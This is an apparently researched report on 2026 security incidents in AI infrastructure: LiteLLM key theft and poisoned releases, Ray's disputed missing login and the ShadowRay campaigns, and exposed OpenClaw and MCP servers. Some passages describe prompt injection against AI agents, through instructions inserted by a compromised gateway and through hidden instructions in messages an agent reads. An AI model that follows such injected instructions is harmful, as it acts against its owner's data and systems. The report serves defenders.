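Stolen provider keys let an intruder use AI models at the owner's expense. Clark (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that one stored record often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit. A thief can also use stolen virtual keys, because LiteLLM by default accepts them from any internet address. On decoy servers described in Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, attackers asked the model behind the gateway to name itself. Wiz thinks they wanted to know the provider before deciding whether to steal the key, use the model or move on.

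Prompts and answers also pass through the gateway, so an intruder who controls it can read them, along with any kept in logs, and could change the answers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates that a compromised gateway can insert instructions to use tools, which could then compromise agents such as Claude Code. An attack on the gateway could therefore spread to the computers of the employees who use it.

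An intruder may also be able to get into the owner's cloud account through the gateway. A cloud machine can get temporary passwords for other cloud services from an internal address that outsiders can't reach. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, administrators can make LiteLLM forward requests to any address, including that one. Wiz, which studied the feature, says it works as intended when administrators are trustworthy, but an intruder with administrator rights could use it to steal the passwords. The damage would then be much smaller if the owner allowed the machine only to call AI models than if it could also read the company's file storage.

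### A few thousand exposed servers

Censys reports that the number of exposed LiteLLM hosts grew 97%, but doesn't give the number itself. The best absolute figure is from Wiz, which scanned 3,074 public LiteLLM servers in February 2026, according to Expert Insights. If Wiz found nearly all of them and growth was steady, there were about 2,300 in October 2025 and 4,500 in July 2026. These estimates are rough because they combine two companies' methods. LiteLLM probably has fewer exposed servers than Langflow and far fewer than n8n.

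Wiz also found that 294 of the servers, almost 10%, accepted the default master key. On releases before 1.82.0, anyone with this key could take full control of the container running LiteLLM with a single request. Updating prevents this, but anyone with the key would still have administrator access until the owner changes it.

### A flaw in the key check

CVE-2026-42208 let strangers read a gateway's database without any key. LiteLLM checks each incoming key by looking it up in the database. In the affected releases, it pasted the key into the text of the database command, so someone could send part of a command in place of a key and the database would run it. Programmers call this mistake SQL injection and have known about it for decades. The fix is the standard one of sending the key to the database separately from the command.

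NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of flaws, gives a severity score of 9.3 and says an attacker may also be able to change data. The flaw affects releases 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. The earliest of these was less than three months old when the fix came out, so servers that hadn't been updated since January did not have the flaw.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
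| 19 April | LiteLLM releases the fix in version 1.83.7 |
| 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory on its own GitHub page |
| 24 April, 16:17 | The advisory appears in GitHub's global database |
| 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attack |
| 8 May | NVD publishes its entry, and CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |

Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* gives the release date. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, confirms that LiteLLM released the fix before the advisory.

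The 36 hours between disclosure and attack in Sysdig's headline are counted from the flaw's entry in GitHub's global database. LiteLLM had published its own advisory five days and seven hours before the attack. Clark chose the later date because many automated alerts rely on the global database, so 36 hours is a fair measure of the warning their users got. Owners who waited for the KEV listing heard about the flaw 12 days after the first attack. CISA then gave federal agencies only three days to act.

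The attacker went directly to the three database tables with the most valuable secrets and knew the unusual spelling of one table's name. Clark suggests the attacker had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from a language model. Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, so its report is evidence of attempted theft but identifies no victims.

Clark tells owners whose vulnerable gateways were open to the internet to replace every key, even without evidence of theft. LiteLLM's Dholakia and Jaffer stress that the impact depends on the setup and recommend searching the database's query history for signs of an attack. Clark's advice is safer, because a search finds nothing if the database kept no history. It also takes more work, since every application that uses a virtual key needs a new one.

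### The poisoned releases of March

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, both containing malware, to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. The attackers, part of a group that Wiz calls TeamPCP, had earlier tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. Through Trivy, they obtained a token that let them publish on PyPI under LiteLLM's name.

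The malware collected cloud passwords, login keys for other machines, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the secrets that build systems use to publish software. In version 1.82.7, it ran when someone started the gateway or loaded its code. In version 1.82.8, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026) repeat this in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Wiz's times imply almost three hours. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI can check its own upload records. Wiz reports that PyPI blocked the releases at 11:25. If so, PyPI's figure puts the first upload at about 8:53, and users had reported malware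 before 10:39, when LiteLLM says the attack began.

Because of this difference, someone who installed LiteLLM at 9:30 that morning could have wrongly felt safe. LiteLLM's notice lists people who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 as possibly affected, although a scanning script on the same page starts its search at 8:00.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases. It estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version automatically. Many people therefore updated without deciding to, because their build systems downloaded LiteLLM again on every run, sometimes only as a dependency of another program.

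The number of victims is much less certain, because one build system can download the same release many times a day. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. With 119,000 downloads, that would average about 48 per organisation. The article also mentions hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines, which is hard to reconcile with the download count unless many pipelines used copies that companies had stored internally.

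The malware did not affect people who stayed on LiteLLM 1.82.6 or earlier, or those who used the official Docker image, which specifies the exact version of each component. Many owners of exposed gateways were therefore probably unaffected, but the malware stole passwords from developers whose machines would not appear in an internet scan.

### A second poisoning in October

After March, LiteLLM moved to a new build system with stricter checks and began signing its Docker images so that users could confirm where the images came from. On 21 October, that system built, signed and published a malicious release, 1.107.0, whose signature would have passed a user's check.

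*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone put the master key for an internal tool for running AI agents in a public code repository. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get a token with control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

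*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the official Docker images also carried the malware, and they stayed available for almost an hour longer. Users who requested "latest" or "main-stable" rather than a numbered version could receive an infected image. A warning in Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41, after PyPI had removed the release but while the Docker images were still available.

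The malware also took provider keys from the gateway's database. Martin cites Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads and found that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within four and a half hours of the upload. The attacker wanted to know which AI models each account could use. A company that learned of the attack the next morning could have been too late even if it replaced its keys promptly.

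### Other incidents in 2026

Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* counts four LiteLLM security events in the first half of 2026. Two are the March poisoning and the database flaw. The others are a bypass of the key check and a chain of flaws that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. With incidents that Wiz does not list, the remaining ones are:

- **Keys in logs (March).** LiteLLM found that an optional filtering feature could write users' keys in plain text to usage logs and monitoring systems.
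- **Running commands (KEV listing in June).** CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands through a function for testing MCP servers. Combined with a flaw in Starlette, a component that LiteLLM uses, it can work without a login. Microsoft thinks the intruder in its case probably got in this way, and Wiz says other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to such attacks.
- **From user to administrator.** Obsidian Security combined three flaws so that a user with few rights could take over the server. It rates the chain at 9.9.
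- **Bypassing the key check (disclosed in June).** CVE-2026-59822 lets a stranger with a made-up key reach the MCP servers behind the gateway.

### How long should an owner wait?

An owner who installs every release immediately gets security fixes early but may also install malware. PyPI recommends a waiting period, often called a cooldown, during which the installer skips new releases. PyPI uses three days as its example, while Wiz suggests 24 hours. All three poisoned LiteLLM releases were gone within three hours, so either delay would have been long enough to avoid them.

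The table applies several policies to LiteLLM's own history, starting from a vulnerable release before the April fix.

| Policy | Poisoned releases | Database flaw, first attacked on 26 April |
|---|---|---|
| Install every release at once | Infected if an update fell within those hours | Fixed on 19 April |
| Wait one day | Spared | Fixed on 20 April |
| Wait three days | Spared | Fixed on 22 April |
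| Wait seven days | Spared | Fixed on 26 April, perhaps after the first attack |
| Stay on 1.82.6 | Spared | Not fixed |

Waiting one to three days before installing a new release would have avoided all of these attacks, but staying on an old release could leave a gateway exposed to the database flaw. After the March attack, LiteLLM published a list of 20 PyPI releases that it had checked for malware. Eight of them had the database flaw, which LiteLLM had not yet announced. LiteLLM also told affected users to switch to "v1.82.6 or earlier". Anyone who did so and then didn't update the gateway was safe from the malware but open to attack a month later.

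Users of other products have less time to patch. Attackers were using Langflow's March flaw within 20 hours of the advisory, so waiting even a day to install a fix could be too long when it comes out with the advisory.

The right delay also depends on where the software runs. Installing a gateway fix a few days early does little for a developer's laptop that nobody can reach from outside, but a poisoned release could steal every password on the laptop. Going without a fix is more dangerous for a gateway on the open internet. Clark and Microsoft both advise against exposing gateways directly, and an owner who follows that advice can wait more safely.

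Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. In March, users sent PyPI 13 reports, the first 79 minutes after the upload. If everyone waited three days, fewer people would run a new release and notice something wrong. Security companies that scan new packages would still catch some malware, but code that stays inactive for a week could still be undetected when the wait ends.

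#### Letting security fixes through

The usual compromise is to delay routine updates and install security fixes immediately. PyPI notes that Renovate and a similar program, Dependabot, do this by default, using a public database of advisories.

An update program can therefore skip the wait for a security fix only once the advisory is in the database it relies on. LiteLLM released its April fix five days before the advisory reached GitHub's global database. A program that used that database and had a three-day wait would have offered the fix as a routine update on 22 April, two days before it could recognise it as urgent. The exception for security fixes would have helped only owners who had set a wait of more than five days.

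It also fails when makers release fixes without announcing them, as Ollama did with Bleeding Llama. LiteLLM fixed the bypass of its key check in version 1.84.0 in April. Wiz's *CVE-2026-59822* dates the disclosure to 30 June, at least two months later, and *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE record to 8 July. Wiz saw an attack on its decoys on 7 July, a day before the CVE record. An owner who installed only announced security fixes had a week to update between the disclosure and that attack. One who installed every release after a week's wait would have had the fix since early May.

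Letting a release skip the wait because its maker labels it a security fix would create another risk. In October, the attacker controlled LiteLLM's repositories and could have labelled the malicious release an urgent security fix. Someone outside the project therefore has to confirm that a fix is real before it can safely skip the wait, and the owner remains vulnerable during that check.

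## Ray: a flaw the maker disputed

People running LiteLLM had to decide how quickly to install each fix, but Ray's best-known flaw had no fix because Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, denied that it was a flaw.

Ray is a free program that divides the work of an ordinary Python program among many machines. The largest AI models don't fit in one machine's memory, so developers join several machines into a cluster. Anyscale claims that Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use Ray in production, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*.

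Each cluster has a dashboard, a web page that shows its machines and their work. The dashboard includes the Jobs API, which people and programs use to submit jobs. A job can be any command, and for years Ray ran jobs without verifying who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could therefore control the cluster.

### Two views of a missing login

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI, along with Sierra Haex, reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four by release 2.8.1 but left the fifth unfixed: CVE-2023-48022, Ray's lack of a login.

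Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run submitted code. A security flaw normally lets an intruder do something they should not be able to do, but everyone with access to a Ray dashboard is supposed to be able to run code. On this view, a private network or firewall should protect the cluster from outsiders.

Anyscale also feared that a login would create a "facade of security" and that owners would trust it instead of isolating their clusters. It acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later as an extra layer. Oligo, which sells attack-detection software, reports that Anyscale postponed the work because it was complex and could break existing setups.

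Oligo answers that many clusters were never on a closed network. Ready-made installation templates on GitHub set the dashboard to accept connections from any network. Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a popular system for managing server software, encouraged users to do the same. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API.

Anyscale's argument works for an isolated cluster, where a login only adds a second barrier. It is much weaker for clusters that owners expose by mistake, which have no other barrier. A login would harm security overall only if it led many other owners to put their clusters online, and Anyscale gave no evidence that it would. Anyscale did require a login on the clusters it hosted for paying customers.

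### How a disputed flaw gets overlooked

A "disputed" mark on a CVE means that someone questions whether the flaw is real or correctly described. The CVE programme doesn't take sides. Ray's missing login has a severity score of 9.8, but Oligo reports that many vulnerability scanners, which check a company's software for known flaws, ignore disputed entries. Google's OSV database did not list the flaw in March 2024, but it now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022*, which is still marked as disputed.

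Even a scanner that includes disputed flaws could miss this one if it relies on the official record. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) lists only releases 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, the two that Bishop Fox had examined. A scanner that flagged only those two would pass release 2.9, which also had no login.

The record also wrongly classes the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. The error probably comes from Bishop Fox (2023), which swapped the CVE numbers of the two flaws in its first advisory and corrected them on 4 December 2023.

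Oligo says static security tools, which examine software without running it, cannot detect attacks through the missing login. Oligo sells monitoring of running programs, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. Owners could still find an open dashboard by scanning their own addresses, and they could block outside access with a firewall without any update from Anyscale.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

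In March 2024, Oligo disclosed that attackers were exploiting Ray's lack of a login to take over clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. It found hundreds of compromised clusters in fields such as education, medicine and video analysis. Most already had cryptocurrency mining software or a hidden connection that let an attacker send commands.

The machines also held passwords for live databases, private login keys and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment service Stripe. Oligo saw evidence that attackers had copied encrypted passwords. For most of the other secrets, Oligo shows that intruders could have taken them, but not that anyone did. A thief with a Hugging Face token could have replaced a company's published models with altered ones, which would have spread the damage to other users.

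Oligo says the attacks had lasted at least seven months, and MITRE's *ShadowRay* also dates their start to September 2023, but the evidence for that date is weak. Oligo found an address that had been accepting connections since 5 September, but the earliest mining software it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Accepting connections does not prove a break-in, so the campaign may have been much shorter.

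Oligo's estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is based on rental prices, which at Amazon could reach $858,480 a year for one such machine. It does not measure what the owners lost or what the attackers earned.

### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign that their company, Oligo, discovered in early November 2025. Different attackers were exploiting the same lack of a login, perhaps since September 2024. Some of the clusters ran up-to-date releases of Ray.

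The attackers spread in two ways. Within a cluster, they submitted a job that told Ray to run their software on every machine, which is a normal use of Ray. They also used captured clusters to search the internet for more open dashboards. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result self-propagating, but they describe the attackers sending the main software after receiving a signal from each new victim. That step may have been manual or automated.

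The attackers again mainly mined cryptocurrency. They aimed to use about 60% of a cluster's processing power, so that owners would be less likely to notice, and hid their use of graphics chips from the dashboard. They also shut down rival miners. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

The intruders copied database passwords, and on one server they could reach 240 GB of source code, models and data. They also ran a tool for overloading other people's websites. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many victims there were.

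Closing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. They stored their software on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and captured machines fetched new versions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and the attackers resumed on GitHub five days later. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened another account within two hours. The victims' dashboards stayed open, so the attackers could return to any cluster they had lost.

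### Were 230,000 servers exposed?

Lumelsky and Elbaz say more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025, but other counts are hundreds of times smaller.

| Source | Date | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | March 2024 | 315 | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard |
| Oligo Security | March 2024 | "Thousands" | Exposed Ray servers |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 365 | Ray services in the search engine FOFA, under a narrower definition |
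| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 | Ray servers, with charts from Shodan |

The two figures from March 2024 may be compatible. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counts dashboards, and a cluster normally has one dashboard no matter how many machines it contains. A few hundred open dashboards could therefore give an attacker control of thousands of servers.

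The same explanation can't justify the figure of 230,000 if it counts addresses that respond over the internet, as Shodan's results normally do. The figure is larger than Censys's October 2025 total for all AI products and more than six times the total that Paganini reports for September 2026.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also contradict themselves. Their text gives both "more than 230,000" and "over 200,000" servers, compared with a few thousand in the first campaign. But a chart caption describes a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number at 20,000 or more.

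False matches and decoys are the most likely explanation. Loose matching once inflated Shodan's count of CODESYS, the industrial control product, by a similar number. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of the servers are decoys, and researchers had good reason to set up more after the publicity in March 2024.

The number of real exposed clusters in late 2025 was probably in the hundreds or low thousands. Censys and Hou et al. got similar results a year apart using different scanners. Even a tenfold rise from Censys's 315 would give only about 3,000. Hou et al.'s narrower definition may have missed some clusters, but it would have to have missed more than 99% of them to fit Oligo's figure.

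A small number can still do a lot of damage, as the cluster with a thousand machines shows. But ranking AI products by Oligo's count would put Ray far ahead of n8n, which is almost certainly wrong.

### From warnings to a required login

After the first campaign, Anyscale published a tool that checks whether outsiders can connect to a cluster. Ray 2.11 included it as a built-in command, according to Ray's *Releases*. The tool uses an Anyscale server to try to connect to the cluster's public address. It can miss an opening if a firewall redirects traffic from a different port, and it can give a false alarm because it does not check which program has answered. It helps only owners who already suspect a problem.

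Ray 2.52.0 added the login in November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale promised it. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* three days after Oligo published its report on the second campaign. The timing may be a coincidence, since a change to so many parts of Ray would take more than a few days to write.

Saglam wrote that the login would "ship as an opt-out", meaning it would be on unless an owner turned it off. In practice, owners had to turn it on. Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026.

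The login uses a token, a long password that every machine in the cluster and every user shares. Anyscale has been making it the default in stages:

| Release | Login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | None |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Available, but off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On by default for clusters on a developer's own machine |
| From 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

According to Ray's documentation for the current release in mid-November 2026, owners of remote clusters, the ones most likely to be on the internet, still had to turn on the login themselves. If an owner starts a cluster by hand without first creating a token, Ray writes a warning to its log and runs without a login.

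Release 2.61 won't start such a cluster until the owner creates a token or deliberately turns off the login, according to Ray's documentation for the coming version. That should prevent far more accidents than a warning in a log, which an owner can overlook, because the owner will notice that the cluster doesn't start.

Anyscale's old worry about a false sense of security still has some basis. The token never expires, and anyone who has it can run code on the whole cluster. It also crosses the network in readable form unless the connection is encrypted, so Ray's documentation still warns against putting a cluster on the internet without encryption. Even so, requiring a token would have prevented anyone without it from submitting the jobs that began both ShadowRay campaigns.

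### Attacks through a browser

A newer flaw, CVE-2025-62593, can expose Ray even on a private machine. It became public in November 2025 and lets a malicious website attack Ray through a developer's browser. Because the browser runs on the same machine as Ray, it can pass on requests that a firewall would have blocked from outside. Ray tried to recognise and reject requests from browsers, but requests from Firefox and Safari could get past the check, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

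This weakens Anyscale's original argument, because the owner may have followed its advice and kept Ray off the internet. A login would probably have stopped the attack, since the malicious website would not have the token. Release 2.52.0, which introduced the login, also fixed this flaw.

The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. The agencies could comply by installing a release that was already nine months old. NVD's entry for the missing login carried no KEV notice in June 2026, despite two known campaigns. This may be because CISA lists only flaws with a clear remedy, and for two years Anyscale offered no release that added a login.

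### Who answers for the default?

The owner of an exposed cluster could have set up a firewall, and the people who wrote installation templates could have kept the dashboard private. Companies that package Ray can also change its settings. For example, Red Hat, which sells business versions of free software, enforces network isolation and a login for Ray clusters in version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform.

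Owners are responsible for what they put online, and Anyscale's documentation did warn them. But only Anyscale could change the default for everyone, and it knew by March 2024 that many owners were missing the warning. Ray's Kubernetes guide also makes it harder to blame only the users. Anyscale could have made Ray refuse outside connections without a token, much as Redis did with its protected mode, long before it built a complete login for every part of Ray.

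A sudden change would have caused problems. Every machine and user in a cluster needs the same token, so an owner who updates without preparing can stop work. Other tools also have to support the login. Anyscale reports that on Kubernetes, turning it on prevented a separate history service from retrieving information about past jobs until version 1.7 of KubeRay, the software that manages Ray there. Such problems justify a gradual change, but they hardly explain why the first optional login took two years.

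The new default in release 2.61 will not protect clusters that nobody updates. A cluster still running a 2024 release will accept jobs from strangers, and some owners who do update will turn the login off to keep old programs working. For both groups, the quickest remedy is still a firewall rule, which works with every release of Ray. Owners whose dashboard has already been open to the internet also need to replace the keys on the cluster and rebuild its machines.

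## OpenClaw and MCP servers: new agent software online within weeks

Ray's users had years to learn to keep its dashboard behind a firewall, but OpenClaw's users had only a few weeks. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that began as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Users install it on a spare laptop or a rented server, connect it to an AI model and send it tasks through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat app. It can answer email, book a table, edit code or run commands on the machine.

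Steinberger first called the program Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the name of Anthropic's AI models. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw a few days later.

### What the control panel allows

The control panel is a web page where the owner chats with the agent and links it to other services. An intruder who gets in can also give the agent orders, which it will carry out with the owner's permissions. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, by Cruz of the security ratings company Bitsight, describes an owner who has linked a mailbox and a company's code on GitHub. The intruder could read and send mail, copy the code and insert malicious changes. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, adds that the panels store keys for several AI services.

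Sources disagree about whether OpenClaw is open to the internet by default. HEAL Security repeats a claim by SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, that OpenClaw accepts connections from every network. Censys and Cruz report that it accepts connections only from the owner's machine until the owner changes a setting. Cruz's account is more convincing because it follows the installation step by step.

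Owners who want to reach the panel from anywhere can accept connections from all networks, but OpenClaw then blocks browsers that connect without encryption. A private network would solve this safely, but Cruz mostly saw owners use two riskier workarounds. Some turned off the check that blocks unfamiliar devices. Others put a proxy on the same machine, which made visitors from the internet look local to OpenClaw and could leave the panel without any login.

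Most of the panels that Censys found in January asked for a token. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without a login, but in early February Cruz still saw people installing Moltbot, which had that option. Even with a login, the program accepted a single letter as the password.

Protecting the panel doesn't stop attacks that reach the agent through the messages it reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* warns that someone can send the agent a message with hidden instructions, which it may follow without the owner noticing.

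### The rise and the rival counts

Pogorelec and Sabin report that Censys counted two exposed panels on 11 January, six days after the first release with a panel. The count rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in the last week of January, reached 85,478 on 7 April and fell to about 54,000 by July.

Other counts of exposed OpenClaw instances differ. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported SecurityScorecard's first result on 9 February, and HEAL Security reported a later one. A news story that month, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, gave a much higher figure from the same company. CyberDesserts (2026) ran its own search of Censys data in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*.

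| Counter | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 11 January | 2 | Control panels |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Panels with one of the two older names |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different installations seen at any time |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | 28,663 | Addresses with a panel |
| SecurityScorecard | Later update | 42,900 | Addresses with a panel |
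| SecurityScorecard | February | Over 135,000 | "Instances" |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Installations on four ports |
| Censys | 7 April | 85,478 | Control panels |
| Censys | July | Over 54,000 | Control panels |

The counts from late January and early February are reasonably consistent, apart from the 135,000. Part of the difference is that some counts are of addresses and others are of instances. SecurityScorecard's first report gave 28,663 addresses but over 40,000 instances, and HEAL Security's article mentions a subgroup of 53,300 instances, more than the 42,900 addresses. The 135,000 may also be cumulative. The coverage doesn't explain how SecurityScorecard got the number, so it is a poor estimate of how many machines were exposed on one day.

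CyberDesserts's reported 53% fall in exposure over six weeks in February and March, from 135,000 to 63,070, is most likely a result of comparing counts of different things. CyberDesserts attributes the fall partly to owners heeding warnings, but Censys's own counts rose from 21,639 at the end of January to 85,478 on 7 April, a week after the CyberDesserts search. That search covered only four ports and only services that Censys had scanned since 30 March, which probably explains much of the gap between 63,070 and 85,478.

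Two even larger figures have similar problems. Claw Times reports that an executive at Cato Networks, a network security company, looked up OpenClaw on Censys during an interview and found almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. Censys itself counted less than a fifth as many that spring, so the search probably matched many pages that were not live panels. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list of 250,586 installations. Each entry shows whether the installation is still active, so the list seems to keep those that have disappeared.

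### Why the number fell after April

No published study has established why Censys counted about 31,000 fewer panels in July than in April.

The known change in defaults does not explain the fall in the count. OpenClaw made a login compulsory at the end of January, but the count kept rising for over two months. Requiring a login also doesn't remove a panel from the count, because Censys counts the page where users enter the token.

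Warnings appeared in January and February, again while the number was rising. They may have persuaded some owners to move their panels to a private network later, but nobody has measured this.

According to CyberDesserts, three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, hosted about half of the installations on 31 March. If one of them had started blocking public panels, thousands would have gone offline at once, but there is no report that any did. China restricted OpenClaw at state companies and government agencies on 11 March, but CyberDesserts thinks that the exposed machines mostly belonged to developers and start-ups, which the restrictions did not cover.

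Installations most likely fell mainly because people lost interest. Cruz found that installations closely followed public attention, with the largest daily jump, 177%, coming immediately after Google searches for "clawdbot" peaked. Many people were trying the program on cheap rented servers and had little reason to keep paying once they stopped using it. This evidence is about the rise in installations, so it only suggests why they later fell.

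Censys could test the explanation by rescanning the addresses from April. Most of the machines in the CyberDesserts search also exposed SSH, a service for remote administration. If a machine still offers SSH but no panel, its owner probably closed the panel or removed OpenClaw. If nothing answers, the owner may have deleted the machine. The test would be imperfect because cloud companies give old addresses to new customers.

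### Flaws and old versions

The best-known early flaw, CVE-2026-25253, could make the panel send its login token to an attacker when the owner opened a malicious link. The attacker could then use the token to control the agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard found three high-severity flaws by early February, all with public exploit code.

The headline of Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* is misleading, because SecurityScorecard considered only 12,812 instances, about a third of the 40,000, vulnerable to remote code execution. In its later update, the number of vulnerable instances had grown by 19% to 15,200, while the number of addresses with panels had grown by 50%, so the vulnerable share probably fell. Owners may have updated their software, but new installations alone could have lowered the share, because new users normally download the latest release.

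No comparable figure exists for July. Coverage of the Censys report gives the share of n8n servers that are outdated, but not the share of OpenClaw panels. Claw Times notes that companies have no central way to update all their copies of OpenClaw and must update each one separately.

### Padilla's study of MCP servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where strangers cannot reach them. Others run on the web so that agents elsewhere can use them. When an agent connects, the server normally sends a list of its tools with instructions for using each one. This also helps attackers, because one program can query any MCP server the same way.

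Older counts of MCP servers are small. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* found 1,862 using Shodan and checked 119 of them by hand, all of which listed their tools without a login. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 on 6 May. Most of that increase probably came from wider coverage, since Censys had started looking for them only on 24 April.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also tested how such servers behave. Padilla, an independent security researcher, collected possible addresses from eleven sources, including software directories, certificate records and search engines. A scanner then sent each address the opening message of MCP and kept those that gave a valid reply. Four rounds of scanning between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 different servers, about 3% of the number known to Censys.

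Padilla tested 414 of them with unusual inputs to see whether a tool would run unintended commands, alter a database query or fetch an internal address. The work led to 68 security advisories, 19 of them public by the time of the paper. One advisory concerned a document search server where a visitor's search text could change the database query. Padilla inferred this from the size of the reply and did not keep any documents. The developer released a fix.

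#### Nine in ten without OAuth

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a login standard that gives a program limited access without sharing the user's password. A server without OAuth can still require a key or a fixed token, so these 380 were not necessarily all open to everyone. In the third round, Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. Padilla argues that many fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, but gives no number.

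The selection of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. Padilla excluded those that answered the opening message with a login error, as a properly configured OAuth server often would. The percentage therefore covers only servers that accepted the opening message without a login.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* gives a better measure of the danger. About 70% of the exposed servers Wiz examined listed all their tools to anyone, 42% returned real data and 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One returned a named person's retirement account balance. But Wiz points out that open access is often intended. A server that provides weather forecasts, for example, may not need a login. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has no obvious reason to play down the risk.

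Wiz also found an exposed MCP server in about one in six cloud environments that used MCP. The earlier figures from its annual report work out to one in 16, so outside scans may miss fewer of these environments than that report suggested.

#### Checking the other figures

Padilla reports that the 640 servers offered 687 tools for running system commands without a login. Censys gives 687 as the number of services with tools for controlling a system, out of the 12,520 services it found in April. The two figures count different things and are unlikely to match by coincidence, so Padilla's should not count as separate evidence. Censys found only about 90 services with tools whose names plainly referred to running commands. It also warns that some alarming servers may be decoys.

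The 68 advisories are stronger evidence because Padilla checked each flaw by hand. They don't give a rate per server, since one server can have several flaws and one flawed program can run on several servers. The automatic tests flagged far more problems. Excluding missing logins, the totals for each type of problem add up to 275, with some servers counted more than once. Padilla gives no error rate for these tests.

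Even some of the confirmed flaws may be less serious than they sound. Padilla asked one server to fetch an internal Amazon address that can provide cloud passwords. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and Padilla concludes that the server could reach the address, but the delay could also mean that the connection timed out. The test shows a real flaw, since the server would try to fetch an address chosen by a stranger, but it doesn't show that the server could obtain passwords.

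The study has one author and draws its sample largely from directories, so it is best read as a demonstration of what can go wrong. The sample probably includes too many servers whose owners wanted them found and too few forgotten company servers.

### When a server disappears

Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third round, 193 (41.6%) did not answer correctly three days later. Padilla thinks many were short-lived experiments or test machines. Some, such as servers on developers' laptops, may only have lost their connection. Others may not have woken in time, because hosting platforms often put idle programs to sleep and Padilla's scanner waited at most ten seconds for a connection.

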